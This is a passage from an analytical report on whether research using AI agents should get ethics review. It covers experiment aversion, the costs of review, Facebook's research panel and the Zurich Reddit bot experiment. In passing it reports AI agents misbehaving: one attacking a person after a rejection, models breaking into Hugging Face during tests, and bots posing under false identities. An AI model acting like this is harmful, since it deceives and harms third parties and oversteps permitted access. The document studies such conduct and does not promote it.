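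The paper appeared online in June 2014 and caused an outcry. Journalists, ethicists, advocacy groups, lawmakers and others criticized Facebook's experiment and similar ones, according to Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. In July the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, responded in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. Verma explained that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the Common Rule when it collected the data, and that the rule didn't forbid the researchers to use them, so the editors had thought it appropriate to publish. But Verma was concerned that Facebook's practices might not have been "fully consistent" with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

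The objection's charge of inconsistency fits this case well. If the Cornell researchers had altered the feeds themselves, their board would almost certainly have had to consider the study, even though users would have seen the same posts. A team could easily exploit such a rule by relabeling its research as a company's internal test.

### The A/B illusion

Some ethicists defended the study. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist, wrote a short and mostly favourable article about it in the journal Nature with five others, and 28 more people signed it. In a longer article the next year, Meyer (2015), in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, argued that critics of such experiments often fall for what she calls the A/B illusion. With the details that Meyer and colleagues added in 2019, the argument goes like this:

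1. Companies, hospitals and governments constantly introduce new products and practices, and for most of these nobody requires evidence of safety or benefit first.
2. Suppose an organisation could introduce either A or B. People would accept either one if everybody got it, and nobody knows which is better.
3. If the organisation gives A to everybody, it doesn't ask for their consent.
4. If it gives A to half of them and B to the rest, it doesn't ask for their consent either, and each person still gets something acceptable.
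5. The test can show which option is better, whereas the rollout can't.
6. It is therefore a mistake to find the test more suspicious than the rollout.

For example, the education company Pearson randomly gave schools one of three versions of its maths and computing software, two with different encouraging messages and one without any. The test drew public criticism, although Meyer and colleagues knew of no complaints about the earlier software, which had no messages for anyone. They doubt that anybody would have complained if Pearson had added encouragement for all students. In the test, students who got no encouragement attempted more problems, so an untested rollout might have made the software worse without anyone noticing.

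Meyer and colleagues accept that some objections to experiments are reasonable, for example when one treatment may already be known to be worse or patients may have good reasons to prefer one. They also think it is often reasonable to demand consent before anyone imposes an untested policy. They object when people demand consent for testing a policy but not for rolling it out.

The Facebook study is an awkward example because of the argument's second step. In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) think that the well-known experiments caused outrage because they included policies that people would object to even outside an experiment. Users would probably have objected if Facebook had announced that it would hide their friends' good news from everybody. Meyer could answer that nobody knew in 2012 which feed was better for people, since some researchers suspected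 that reading about other people's happiness was depressing. But a user might object to a company adjusting the emotional content of the feed in either direction.

### Does the argument apply to agents?

Suppose the company that makes the designer's agent plans to switch all its customers' emails to a new wording. It could first try the new wording on half of the emails. Marta gets an email either way, and neither version is obviously worse for her. Meyer's argument is strong in this case. A rule that required committee approval for the trial but not for the switch would be hard to defend.

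The university's email is different, because nobody would have sent it without the study. If the team writes to 1,000 shop owners and each loses ten minutes, the study causes the whole loss of about 167 hours. A company that tests a new wording on emails it would have sent anyway doesn't cause that loss, because the recipients would lose the time even without the test. Comparing two wordings wouldn't change this for the university, since both groups would still get an email they wouldn't otherwise have received. The alternative to the experiment is no contact at all, so showing that it is no worse than sending everyone version A doesn't justify it.

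In many agent studies, people encounter the agent only because of the study. AI Village's thank-you emails had no second version, and if the staff had chosen a different goal that week, Pike would probably have heard nothing. The Zurich team's accounts wouldn't have posted their comments without the experiment. Using a single version of those comments for everyone would also have been unacceptable, because the forum banned undisclosed AI content.

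An opponent of review could reply that other agents will write to Marta anyway. iLands agents already pitch to founders, and the university's email may look like just another pitch. This reply works only if the study replaces contact that would otherwise happen, or observes it. The university's emails add to that contact, because the other agents don't send fewer as a result. Researchers could instead analyse the results of emails that a company's agents are already sending, much as in the heavily criticised partnership between Cornell and Facebook. This design adds the least contact, but it depends on the company's willingness to share its data and raises privacy problems of its own.

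A better reply, which doesn't depend on what would happen otherwise, is that if the designer may email every bicycle shop in town, the university may too, and neither needs Marta's consent. This is a good argument if the designer's emails are acceptable, but Willison would deny that they are, because he thinks only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. If he is right, both should stop, and the lack of review for commercial agents doesn't excuse the research. Trott makes a similar point about the Zurich experiment. AI accounts with false identities would probably have appeared online without it, but if it is wrong for other people to use them, researchers need a reason for doing so themselves.

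### Do people object to experiments as such?

Meyer's argument depends on many people judging a test more harshly than a rollout. To check this, Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each participant read about a decision to introduce option A, introduce option B or run an experiment comparing them, and rated how appropriate the decision was from 1 to 5.

In the first study, 413 people rated a hospital director's efforts to prevent infections from catheters. Printing safety precautions on doctors' badges got an average rating of 3.93, and putting them on a poster got 4.35. Randomly assigning patients to one or the other got 2.74. The gap between the policies and the experiment was smaller in six of seven other settings, where it averaged 0.44 standard deviations. For workplace retirement plans, 19% of people objected to each policy and 37% to the experiment. Healthcare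 workers reacted much as the public did.

None of the descriptions mentioned consent. In the four experiments where the researchers analysed people's explanations, 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a rollout. Meyer had described this inconsistency, though most people who read about a test didn't bring up consent.

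Dietvorst and colleagues argued that these comparisons could make people seem averse to experiments when they aren't. They imagined serving people a dessert with either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, then 30% will object to each dessert but 60% will object to a random choice between them, even though nobody dislikes randomness itself. They argued that the experiment should instead be compared with the option each person likes least.

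They couldn't make that comparison directly, because each person in the original studies had rated only one option. So they estimated it for seven settings, using a new sample of 99 people to measure how strongly ratings of A and B were correlated. Ratings averaged 3.48 for the experiment and 3.44 for the worse option, so the aversion disappeared. They left out the catheter study and a similar one about blood pressure drugs, but thought both had other flaws. For instance, only the description of the experiment revealed that the doctor was unsure which drug was best.

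The same three researchers, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, had reached a similar result in *Critical condition* (2020), which reports six studies of changes that companies might make. When people accepted every change, they also accepted an experiment on those changes, even if it involved deception and no consent. When they found one of the changes unacceptable, they also found the experiment unacceptable, but less so than the change itself.

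In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) then had 1,955 people rate all three options, the comparison the critics wanted. In every setting except the design of self-driving cars, four of the five, people on average rated the experiment below the policy they personally liked least. Across the five settings, 44% ranked the experiment worst, but 37% ranked it best. This answers the statistical criticism, but not the complaint that some descriptions gave people other reasons to dislike the experiment.

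*Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023) reports one exact repetition of the original study and six variations, with 5,200 participants in total. The variations used different wording, more response options and participants from several Western countries. Only the exact repetition reproduced the original result, according to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*. The paper concludes that there is too little evidence of a general aversion to experiments.

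Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that a successful replication is evidence for the effect. They argued that the other six studies changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which change made the difference. They added that participants had to rate several hospitals on six measures each and may have stopped paying attention, and that some of those measures did show aversion. Their point about the cause is convincing, but none of the scenarios involved agents, and an effect that can vanish when researchers rewrite the scenario is a poor basis for predictions about them.

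Vogt and colleagues still found the aversion in medicine when they surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public in 2020 and 2021. Depending on the scenario, between 28% and 57% rated the experiment below both of the options it compared. The aversion was weakest for trials of new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, perhaps because doctors clearly didn't yet know what worked. Vogt and colleagues also mention separate research in which many people objected even when told that participants would give consent. If that holds more widely, asking for consent would remove only part of the opposition.

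### From attitudes to ethics

People who disapprove of an experiment may still choose to run it. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, studied a German programme that helps poor households replace old refrigerators. When they asked which way of running the programme was morally most appropriate, 39% of people picked a randomized experiment. They then gave 500 other people a real chance to decide for 200 households, and 72% chose the experiment. So did 67% of 75 policy-makers and practitioners. Participants had a selfish reason to want the data, because they might later earn money by predicting the results, but making this much more likely had no significant effect on their choices. People seem to weigh their moral doubts about experiments against what they could learn.

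None of these surveys can settle whether an experiment is wrong. Most people might approve of a study that treats a few people badly or, as Meyer thinks often happens, condemn a harmless one out of confusion. And if people do judge tests and rollouts inconsistently, the surveys don't show which judgment is mistaken. Meyer wants people to be more relaxed about tests, but they could instead become stricter about rollouts and expect companies to ask or at least inform people before trying something new on them.

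Attitudes are better evidence about what people expect and what would upset them, and both matter to a board considering a waiver. If most shop owners said they wouldn't mind a short email from a university's agent as long as it mentioned the study, a board would have some reason to think the study respects their interests. Marta herself still wouldn't have consented, and she might be one of those who mind. Survey samples may also be too favourable to research. Most of these participants had signed up to answer researchers' questions for money, and people who dislike experiments are less likely to sign up.

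The surveys also compare tests with rollouts, but the dispute about agents is mainly over who sends the message and why. A more useful survey would show volunteers the email that Marta received, tell some that it came from a university study and others from a web designer, and ask how much they would mind getting it. If both groups minded equally, their complaint would be about unsolicited messages from agents, and a rule covering only research would miss most of what bothers them.

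## Can reviewing only research do more harm than good?

A rule that misses most unwanted messages from agents could still be worth having, provided it doesn't make the rest of the problem worse, as safety rules sometimes do. *Research Exceptionalism* gives the example of road humps, which slow drivers down in towns but also delay people on their way to emergency treatment.

Ethics review of agent research could backfire by delaying or deterring studies that would have revealed dangers in products already on sale. It could also lead researchers to relabel their work as product testing or a hobby, move it to companies that no committee supervises, or leave the results unpublished.

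### Delayed and abandoned studies

Nobody seems to have measured how long ethics committees take to review studies of AI agents, so the available figures come from health research. The Health Research Authority's *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025* (2026) reports that British committees took a median of 29 days to give an opinion on commercially sponsored studies in 2025 and 28 days on others. Full approval for research in the health service in England and Wales took 70 to 73 days. *Factors influencing the time to ethics and governance approvals for clinical trials*, which covers 150 site openings, mostly in Australia, reports a median of 48 days for ethics approval and a maximum of 369.

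Individual cases can be far worse. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, interviewed researchers who had waited two and a half years for permission to study samples that a biobank already held. Their university made them use its own application writer, who took six months to produce a first draft. IFP later described the study to an independent board, which thought the study would almost certainly have been ruled exempt, in about a week and for $1,105. IFP wants researchers to be free to choose their own board, so it had a reason to look for bad cases, but this one is hard to defend.

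A two-month wait can matter a great deal in research on agents. OpenClaw came out in November 2025, and by February 2026 an agent running on it had attacked Shambaugh. A team that applied to study OpenClaw the day it was released and waited 50 days would have had only a few weeks before the attack to learn how such agents respond to rejection and to warn volunteers. Agents also change during a study. If the team wanted to switch to a newer model halfway through, a committee might treat this as a substantial amendment, which British committees take a median of 19 days to review.

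Even in medicine, people disagree about how much harm review delays do. Joshua Pearce of Western University argued in *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* that slow committees cause patients to die. Min-Fu Tsan replied that Pearce had no data showing that review delays trials at all. Pearce (2026) then listed several studies in *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"*, including one of a "Real-Time IRB" that cut the turnaround from 63 days to 18.8. This is good evidence both that the delay was real and that a board can remove most of it without giving up review.

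The medical argument applies only in part to agents. Patients benefit directly when an effective drug arrives sooner, but a finding about agents protects people only once someone acts on it. AI Village's published account of its agents' autumn emails didn't prevent the Christmas ones. If the people who run agents ignore a warning, delaying it by two months makes little difference.

A team can also do other work while it waits. If it needs three weeks to build the agent and test it on dummy accounts, a four-week review delays the study by one week. The loss is more serious when review deters a study altogether, but such studies are almost impossible to count because researchers don't usually record the ideas they drop.

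### The obstacles that outside researchers already face

Ethics review would add to the obstacles that outside researchers already face. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that developers' terms of service often prohibit research into the safety of their systems, so an outsider who demonstrates a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor that would protect people who test AI systems in good faith from bans and lawsuits.

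They have had limited success. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection. American law provides some protection. According to CyberScoop, the Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would stop charging security researchers who act in good faith. The Copyright Office has indicated that some common ways of testing AI probably don't break the law against bypassing digital locks. But it granted no exemption, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that other techniques may still be illegal. In January 2026 the security company HackerOne published a standard safe harbor that organisations can choose to adopt.

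*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes protecting researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions, but only if they disclose flaws responsibly, don't misuse sensitive information and break no other laws. Developers could promise most of this protection in their terms of service without waiting for legislation.

A company's staff can already test its agent without fear of losing their accounts, while a university team may be able to test it only as long as the company tolerates it. If the university team also needs a committee's approval and the company doesn't, more of the testing will probably be done by people with a commercial interest in the result.

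But a safe harbor limits what the developer can do to researchers. It doesn't change what researchers owe to third parties, so permission to probe a model doesn't cover emailing bicycle shops. If developers put too many obstacles in the way of outside researchers, the obvious remedy is to remove those obstacles, not the check meant to protect Marta.

### Work under another label

Under the proposal only a study needs approval, so the easiest way to avoid review is to deny that the work is a study. What people call their work already affects whether it gets reviewed. Wilson and Hunter mention student projects that are really audits, which only check a local service against a preset standard. Committees often review these harmless projects anyway because somebody described them as research. Riskier work can presumably escape review if nobody calls it research.

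A graduate student who wants to see whether an agent can earn money could avoid ethics review by running it from a private account, calling it a weekend project and writing about it later. Nobody could easily prove that she had planned to publish all along, just as nobody can check what MJ Rathbun's operator intended.

However, if the student runs the agent exactly as she would have without the rule, the people it contacts are no worse off, and the rule has merely failed to help them. Relabeling harms them only if it changes what she does. For example, she might stop asking her supervisor for advice, or hide her university's name so that recipients don't know where to complain.

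### Work that moves to companies

Mollen worries mainly about partnerships between universities and companies. A company can collect data that a university's researchers might not get approval to collect. The researchers then analyse "existing" data, which doesn't trigger a review. The Facebook study passed Cornell's board in much this way, though Mollen doesn't suggest the researchers were trying to avoid review. An agent company could likewise email 1,000 shop owners and give the university a spreadsheet of their replies.

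Mollen treats this loophole as a reason to regulate companies more, but he concedes that his argument "can swing in two ways". Regulators can close the gap between a strict rule and a lax one by tightening the lax rule or by relaxing the strict one. Mollen quotes the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, who thought that if companies' social media experiments need no consent or oversight, "we should be having a conversation about exempting academics, too."

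Mollen believes the case for tightening is stronger, but leaves others to make it. Regulatory arbitrage alone can't support that case, because a gap between the rules for research and commercial agents doesn't show which rule is better. That depends on whether review prevents more harm than it causes, and Mollen acknowledges there is little evidence that research ethics rules reduce risk.

Drug research offers some support for tightening the rules for companies. The US Food and Drug Administration requires ethics review for clinical studies of the products it regulates, whoever pays for them, so a drug company can't avoid review by moving a trial out of a university. Companies seem able to work under this kind of rule. British ethics committees received 1,028 applications for commercially sponsored studies in 2025, 5% more than the year before. But drug companies already need a regulator's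 permission to sell their products, and most agent companies don't.

Grimmelmann also makes the practical argument that companies would have every incentive to help fix the Common Rule's faults if they knew they had to deal with it, but will fight to stay exempt as long as they think it doesn't cover them.

Strangers aren't necessarily worse off when a study moves to a company, because the company that makes an agent can probably watch it and switch it off more easily than a university team can. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during the company's internal tests, so that advantage doesn't always help.

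### Findings that nobody publishes

*Exploring Ethics*, a paper on digital health companies, notes that the law doesn't always require companies to get a review board's approval, but peer-reviewed journals typically do. A company or hobbyist who skipped review may therefore be unable to publish in a journal. This would be especially bad for third parties, because Marta would still get the email and nobody would learn anything from it.

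Journals have less power over research on agents. AI Village and AISI both reported their results themselves, without needing an editor's permission. A review requirement is therefore less likely to keep such findings from being published, but it is also harder for journals to enforce.

Commercial secrecy is probably a bigger threat. The developers of most agents in the AI Agent Index disclosed no internal safety results. If testing moved from universities to companies like these, many of the results would probably stay private.

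### What review costs and what it achieves

*Status of healthcare studies submitted to UK research ethics committees for approval* (Arshad and Arkwright, 2008) estimates that each British application in 2004–5 cost £1,650, about half of which applicants bore. The figure is too old to use today.

A newer figure covers only volunteers' time, which the Health Research Authority estimates at more than 77,000 hours a year. If the volunteers spent all of it on the 3,990 studies that received a final opinion in 2025, each study would take about 19 hours. The true figure must be lower, because the volunteers also deal with thousands of amendments.

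Even a study that escapes full review can involve a lot of paperwork. Coleman cites a survey in which a significant minority of American institutions made researchers complete a full application before starting exempt research. This requirement added an average of 13 pages and 68 questions. IFP thinks that fees and forms matter less than delay, which leaves staff idle and postpones results.

Much less is known about the benefits. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness of Research Ethics Review* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) found 198 studies of how committees work. Of these, 147 examined administrative processes and only seven studied research participants. None was a controlled trial. In *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?*, Coleman and Bouësseau (2008) had already complained that audits look at committees' structure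 and procedures, and so can't answer many of the most important questions about them.

GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the two American agencies responsible for review boards had not assessed how well the boards protect people. One agency aimed to do only three or four routine inspections a year, though the country had about 2,300 boards. GAO recommended that the agencies look for ways to measure effectiveness. The agencies consulted advisers and held a public meeting in October 2024, but the health department adopted no new measures.

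This lack of evidence doesn't show that review fails, because harms that a committee prevents are as hard to see as warnings that nobody publishes. Agent studies might be easier to assess than medical ones, because operators can log every message an agent sends. Someone could then compare the number of false claims per hundred emails in studies with and without a committee's approval.

### A simple account of net benefit

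All these effects can go into one sum:

Net benefit = P − C − V − M + S

- P is the harm that review prevents in the studies it covers. It includes harm that third parties avoid because researchers drop a study.
- C is the cost of review, meaning fees and the time that applicants and committees spend on it.
- V is the value of findings that the public loses or gets late. Most of it is harm from agents of every kind that the findings would have prevented.
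- M is the added harm from work that moves out of review. It counts only harm beyond what the same work would have done if there had been no rule.
- S is the harm that people avoid elsewhere because companies and hobbyists copy the researchers' standard.

Measuring everything in dollars is crude, since nobody can put a dollar figure on being the target of a blog post like MJ Rathbun's. But it lets readers see which terms matter most.

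The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose researchers in a country plan 100 agent studies a year, and each would do an average of $20,000 of harm to third parties without review. Each study's findings are worth $200 a day to the public until the agents it tested become obsolete. If the findings are not delayed, they are useful for 200 days and worth $40,000 in total.

A new rule now sends every study to a committee. Review takes 50 days and costs $2,000 per approved study. Ninety studies go ahead after approval and do half as much harm as they would have without review. Researchers abandon five. The remaining five move to companies, where each does $4,000 more harm than before and nobody publishes the results.

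| Term | Calculation | Effect on net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| P, harm prevented | 90 × $10,000 + 5 × $20,000 | +$1,000,000 |
| C, cost of review | 90 × $2,000 | −$180,000 |
| V, findings lost or delayed | 90 × 50 days × $200 + 10 × $40,000 | −$1,300,000 |
| M, added harm from work that moves | 5 × $4,000 | −$20,000 |
| S, harm avoided through copying | Assumed to be zero | $0 |
| Net benefit | | −$500,000 |

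In this example, review halves the harm done by the studies it approves but still leaves people $500,000 worse off. It breaks even when P + S = C + V + M. Each day of delay costs $18,000 across the 90 studies, so review would break even if the committee answered in about 22 days instead of 50. If the committee still took 50 days, it would have to prevent about 78% of the harm in the studies it approves, rather than 50%. Review would also break even if copying were worth $500,000.

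The value of the findings affects the result most. If each study's findings were worth $100 a day instead of $200, V would fall to $650,000 and review would have a net benefit of $150,000. Nobody has good figures for this value in real agent studies. The counterproductive version of the objection could therefore be right about a slow review of every study, but its supporters would have to estimate what the findings are worth to show it.

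### A faster review of fewer studies

The result changes if the committee examines only the studies most likely to do harm. Suppose 20 of the 100 studies involve deceiving people or switching off a model's safeguards, and that these 20 would do $80,000 of harm each. The other 80 would do $5,000 each, so the total is still $2 million. Researchers running the 80 safer studies fill in a short form, which costs $100, and start at once. The committee reviews the other 20 studies and answers in 20 days.

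If the committee again halves the harm, and the same proportions of researchers drop or move their studies, 18 of the 20 studies go ahead, one stops and one moves to a company. Review then prevents $800,000 of harm. It costs $44,000, the public loses findings worth $152,000, and the study that moves adds $4,000 of harm. The net benefit is $600,000.

Most of this improvement comes from leaving the 80 safer studies alone. Even if the committee took 50 days to review the other 20 studies, the net benefit would still be $492,000. With the 20-day review, the committee would break even by preventing only about 8% of the harm in the studies it approves. This much lower threshold is helpful because nobody knows how much harm committees really prevent. The short form could miss some dangerous studies, but even if it missed half of them, the net benefit would still be $295,000.

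Committees can work this quickly when they have to. On 24 June 2026, Oxford researchers applied to test an Ebola vaccine. A committee reviewed the trial five days later and gave its final opinion on 13 July (Health Research Authority, 2026). American boards also sorted studies by risk early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *A snapshot of U.S. IRB review of COVID-19 research* reports that the boards it examined used exemptions and expedited review for the vast majority of new COVID-19 studies. This probably left them more time for the riskier ones.

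But fast-track review isn't always faster. *Operational Research to Support Rapid Evidence-Based Responses to Outbreaks* describes 16 COVID-19 studies for which ethics review took a median of 50 days. Twelve of the teams used expedited review, and it didn't shorten the wait. The teams blamed, among other things, how often committees met and reviewers' unfamiliarity with this kind of research. Committees that have never reviewed research on AI agents could easily have the same problem. In the mostly Australian trials, sorting applications by risk was associated with shorter waits, but the association disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

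### Why a small share can be enough

The futility version of the objection assumes that a rule protects people only in proportion to the share of agents it covers. Suppose all the agents in the invented country do $200 million of harm a year, including the $2 million from research. The faster, selective review prevents $800,000 of this, or 0.4%. Rejecting the rule because that percentage is small would leave the country $600,000 worse off.

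The money and effort that review takes depend on how many studies the committee examines, not on how many agents there are. If commercial agents did twice as much harm, the percentage would fall to about 0.2%, but review would prevent just as much harm in the studies it covered. A small percentage is a good reason to regulate commercial agents first if the same money and effort would prevent more harm there, but it doesn't show that reviewing research is a waste.

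The number of agents outside research does affect how much a warning is worth. If it doubled the value of each finding, slow review of every study would leave people $1.8 million worse off instead of $500,000, while selective review would still leave them $448,000 better off. A large commercial market therefore strengthens the argument against slow review much more than the argument against review in general.

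The researchers' precautions also do more good in a large market if companies and hobbyists copy them. Reducing the $198 million of harm from those groups' agents by about a quarter of 1% would cancel the $500,000 loss from the slow review.

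## Does review of research change how other agents are run?

Some defenders of review expect companies and hobbyists to copy what researchers do, though neither is obliged to. They argue that researchers should meet a higher standard even if nobody else does yet, because research practice becomes the model for products, platforms and laws. This argument is known as the norm-setting reply.

Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, come close to this argument when they criticize the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit. They don't expect bad people to stop using AI to manipulate others, but they think universities and researchers "should be setting a higher standard." This could be a moral claim that other people's bad conduct doesn't excuse one's own, or a causal claim that others will follow their example.

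The moral claim doesn't depend on evidence about anyone else. If it is wrong for the university to send Marta a false statement about her shop, it is still wrong when a thousand companies do the same. But this only shows that researchers should behave well, which they could do without a committee. It also doesn't answer the futility version of the objection, because Marta still receives the other thousand emails. The causal claim, if true, would answer that version.

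For the causal claim to be true, review has to improve what researchers do, and other operators have to change their practice as a result. Suppose a committee tells the university team to make its agent check the opening hours and write to each shop only once. The team publishes these settings, and the company behind the web designer's agent adopts them for all its customers, so one review improves thousands of emails. The company might also adopt the precautions because it hires someone from the team, or because a journal or funder requires them in joint projects. An email provider or a legislature could make them compulsory.

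Nobody seems to have measured whether reviewing research on AI agents changes how other agents are run. The best evidence comes from what happened after Facebook and the University of Zurich each ran an experiment on social media users.

### Facebook's review panel

After the outcry over the emotional contagion study, Facebook set up its own review process. Schroepfer, the company's chief technology officer, announced it in *Research at Facebook* in October 2014. He wrote that the reaction had caught Facebook unprepared and that a wider and more senior group should have reviewed the study. From then on, research would get extra review if it focused on a particular group, such as people of a certain age, if it focused on something deeply personal, such as emotions, or if it involved working with academics. The contagion study would have qualified because it dealt with emotions and had Cornell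 authors.

*Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016) describes the process as it worked two years later. Employees had to propose every project to a research lead, an expert in the field with training in research ethics. The lead could quickly approve ordinary product tests, such as changing the colour of a button, and sent sensitive proposals to a group of five experts in research, ethics, law and policy. These studies could start only when all five agreed that the benefits were clear and the researchers had addressed the possible downsides.

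Facebook's review was stricter than a university board's in two ways. It covered internal work as well as research Facebook might publish, so employees couldn't avoid review by calling a study a product test. It also required all five experts to agree, whereas a university board needs only a majority.

In other respects the group was weaker than a university board. It had no outside member, and the company declined to name the five employees on it, according to the Benton Institute. The group also counted benefits to Facebook in a study's favour. Neither Schroepfer nor Jackman mentioned asking users for consent, although the lack of consent was a central complaint about the 2014 study. Facebook seems to have copied the practice of having a committee weigh risks against benefits, but not the rule that people should be able to refuse.

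The Petrie-Flom Center (2014), a health law centre at Harvard, said that nobody could tell whether the new panel was a good thing without knowing much more about its members and process. Jackman later described the process.

Trained staff carried research norms into Facebook. Consumerist's *Facebook Now Has An Internal Panel Reviewing Research On You* (2016) reports that the company hired a former manager of Stanford University's review board to head the process. Facebook also added its research rules to the six-week course for new engineers. But MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's rules for experimenting on you* reports that Jackman called the process in large part a "response to feedback we've received". Public anger made Facebook want a review process, and universities had a model for one and people who knew how to run it.

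Jackman hoped that publishing the process would help other companies set up their own. There is little sign that many did. *A push for meaningful corporate data research ethics reviews is underway*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, found little indication that companies' standard practice for evaluating research had caught up with modern uses of data, even after the contagion study and later scandals. Mollen quotes the researcher Rahman, who writes that most platforms that experiment on online workers have no internal or external mechanism to ensure that an experiment clearly benefits their users.

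### Research review at Meta since 2021

There seems to be no recent public account of the five-person group. Most public information about research review at Meta, formerly Facebook, comes from former employees who accuse the company of using review to protect itself.

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, made internal company documents public. Jason Sattizahn, who worked at Meta for more than six years, told a Senate committee in written answers that lawyers afterwards reviewed research on sensitive subjects at every stage (*Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, 2025). He says they told him he couldn't do some studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to know the results. He also says that they edited the findings of every report he published internally after Haugen's disclosures, with rare exceptions.

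Cayce Savage studied young users of Meta's virtual reality headsets. In *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025), she says that lawyers rejected her proposal to investigate what kinds of harm children were experiencing, and never let her do research with children under 13. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, a bipartisan group of senators described a "Social Issues Protocol" that requires additional review of research on matters such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying (U.S. Senate, 2025).

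Meta denies much of this. It told the Washington Post that its lawyers only give advice and never edit results, and that research leaders decide which studies to pursue. It also said it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Savage answered that approving a study is different from carrying it out. In August 2026 the states suing Meta presented evidence in a California trial that Instagram's lawyers had removed data from a teen-safety presentation, according to Law360's *'News To Me': Instagram CEO Unaware Its Attys Deleted Data*. That evidence is hard to reconcile with the claim that lawyers only advise, though it concerns a presentation, not a research report.

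Nothing public connects these lawyers with the 2014 panel. Savage wrote that no other body at Meta had this kind of power over research. If she is right, the panel had closed, lost its veto or never dealt with work like hers. She may also not have known about the panel.

If the former employees are right, Meta's review was strict but did little for the people it should have protected. Jackman's group and the lawyers both gave sensitive subjects extra scrutiny, but Jackman's group was supposed to ask whether a study might hurt users, while the lawyers, according to Sattizahn, asked whether its findings might hurt Meta. A company that makes agents could also use review to protect itself, for example by refusing to let its staff count how many strangers complain about the agent's emails. Copying the procedure of ethics review is therefore not enough, because someone outside the company also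 has to be able to check what the reviewers are protecting.

Trained staff couldn't prevent this alone. Sattizahn says that when he and others objected, the lawyers warned them of "negative outcomes" unless they followed legal advice. Six current and former employees eventually took their complaints to Congress, so the researchers' standards did have some effect, by giving Congress evidence against the company.

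### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The University of Zurich's committee reviewed the Reddit study in April 2024 along with three other planned studies, none of which used AI bots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The committee approved the study but called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. Such advice isn't legally binding, a university spokesperson told 404 Media for *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

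The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025, and the team posted more than 1,700 comments. Some accounts pretended to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Alpert and Adams add that the team had presented a plan for arguments based on people's values, then, without seeking approval, switched to arguments personalised to each user.

The committee warned the researchers about the secrecy and the rule-breaking in advance, but they went ahead with both. Review didn't change how they ran their own agents, so their study couldn't be a good example to companies. An American board could have refused the study or required the moderators' permission first.

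Even a binding decision might not have been enough, because a researcher who leaves a university can carry out the same plan without its committee's oversight. The university says that the lead researcher left in September 2024 before starting the study, and that nobody at Zurich was working on it while it ran. But the forum's moderators had already reported that the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she didn't know whether the university or individuals had conducted the research.

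It is also unclear how much a stricter committee would have foreseen. The Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), would have required the researchers to get the moderators' authorisation, tell participants afterwards and let them withdraw their data. The AI posed as a trauma therapist, which she thought probably took the study out of the low-risk category, but she admitted that she might not have predicted it.

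### What changed after Zurich

The university first defended publication. According to Retraction Watch, its committee told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. Within days the researchers decided not to publish, and they later apologised. The university opened an investigation, and the committee said it intended to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before experiments begin. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) followed from the same dispute and, like the other responses, was about how academics should behave.

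Reddit banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the team. It had already caught 21 of the 34 accounts the researchers disclosed. In early May 2025 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said outside services would help verify that some users were human. *Reddit says AI bots are too good now some users must verify* (Gülen, 2025) presents the plan as a response to the experiment.

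Reddit's broader rules for bots came almost a year later, in March 2026. Under the new policy, permitted automated accounts carry an "[App]" label and suspicious accounts may have to show that a human is behind them, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). The labels were due to appear on account profiles from 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). The policy covers companies' bots and anonymous ones as well as researchers', so it is the best example here of a disclosure standard that applies to everyone.

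The Zurich experiment was probably only a small part of the reason for Reddit's policy. Reddit removes an average of 100,000 bot accounts a day. PPC Land attributes the policy to the growth of AI-generated content and automated accounts, and its timeline of the events leading up to the policy doesn't mention the experiment. Reddit also has a commercial motive, since advertisers and AI companies pay for access to conversations between real people.

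Reddit's new policy might not stop a second Zurich experiment. It allows AI-written text across the site if a human is behind the account, and lets each community set its own rule. The Zurich team said it had checked every comment by hand before posting, so one of its members could probably have passed a test for being human. The forum's ban on undisclosed AI content would still have applied, but the team knowingly broke that ban.

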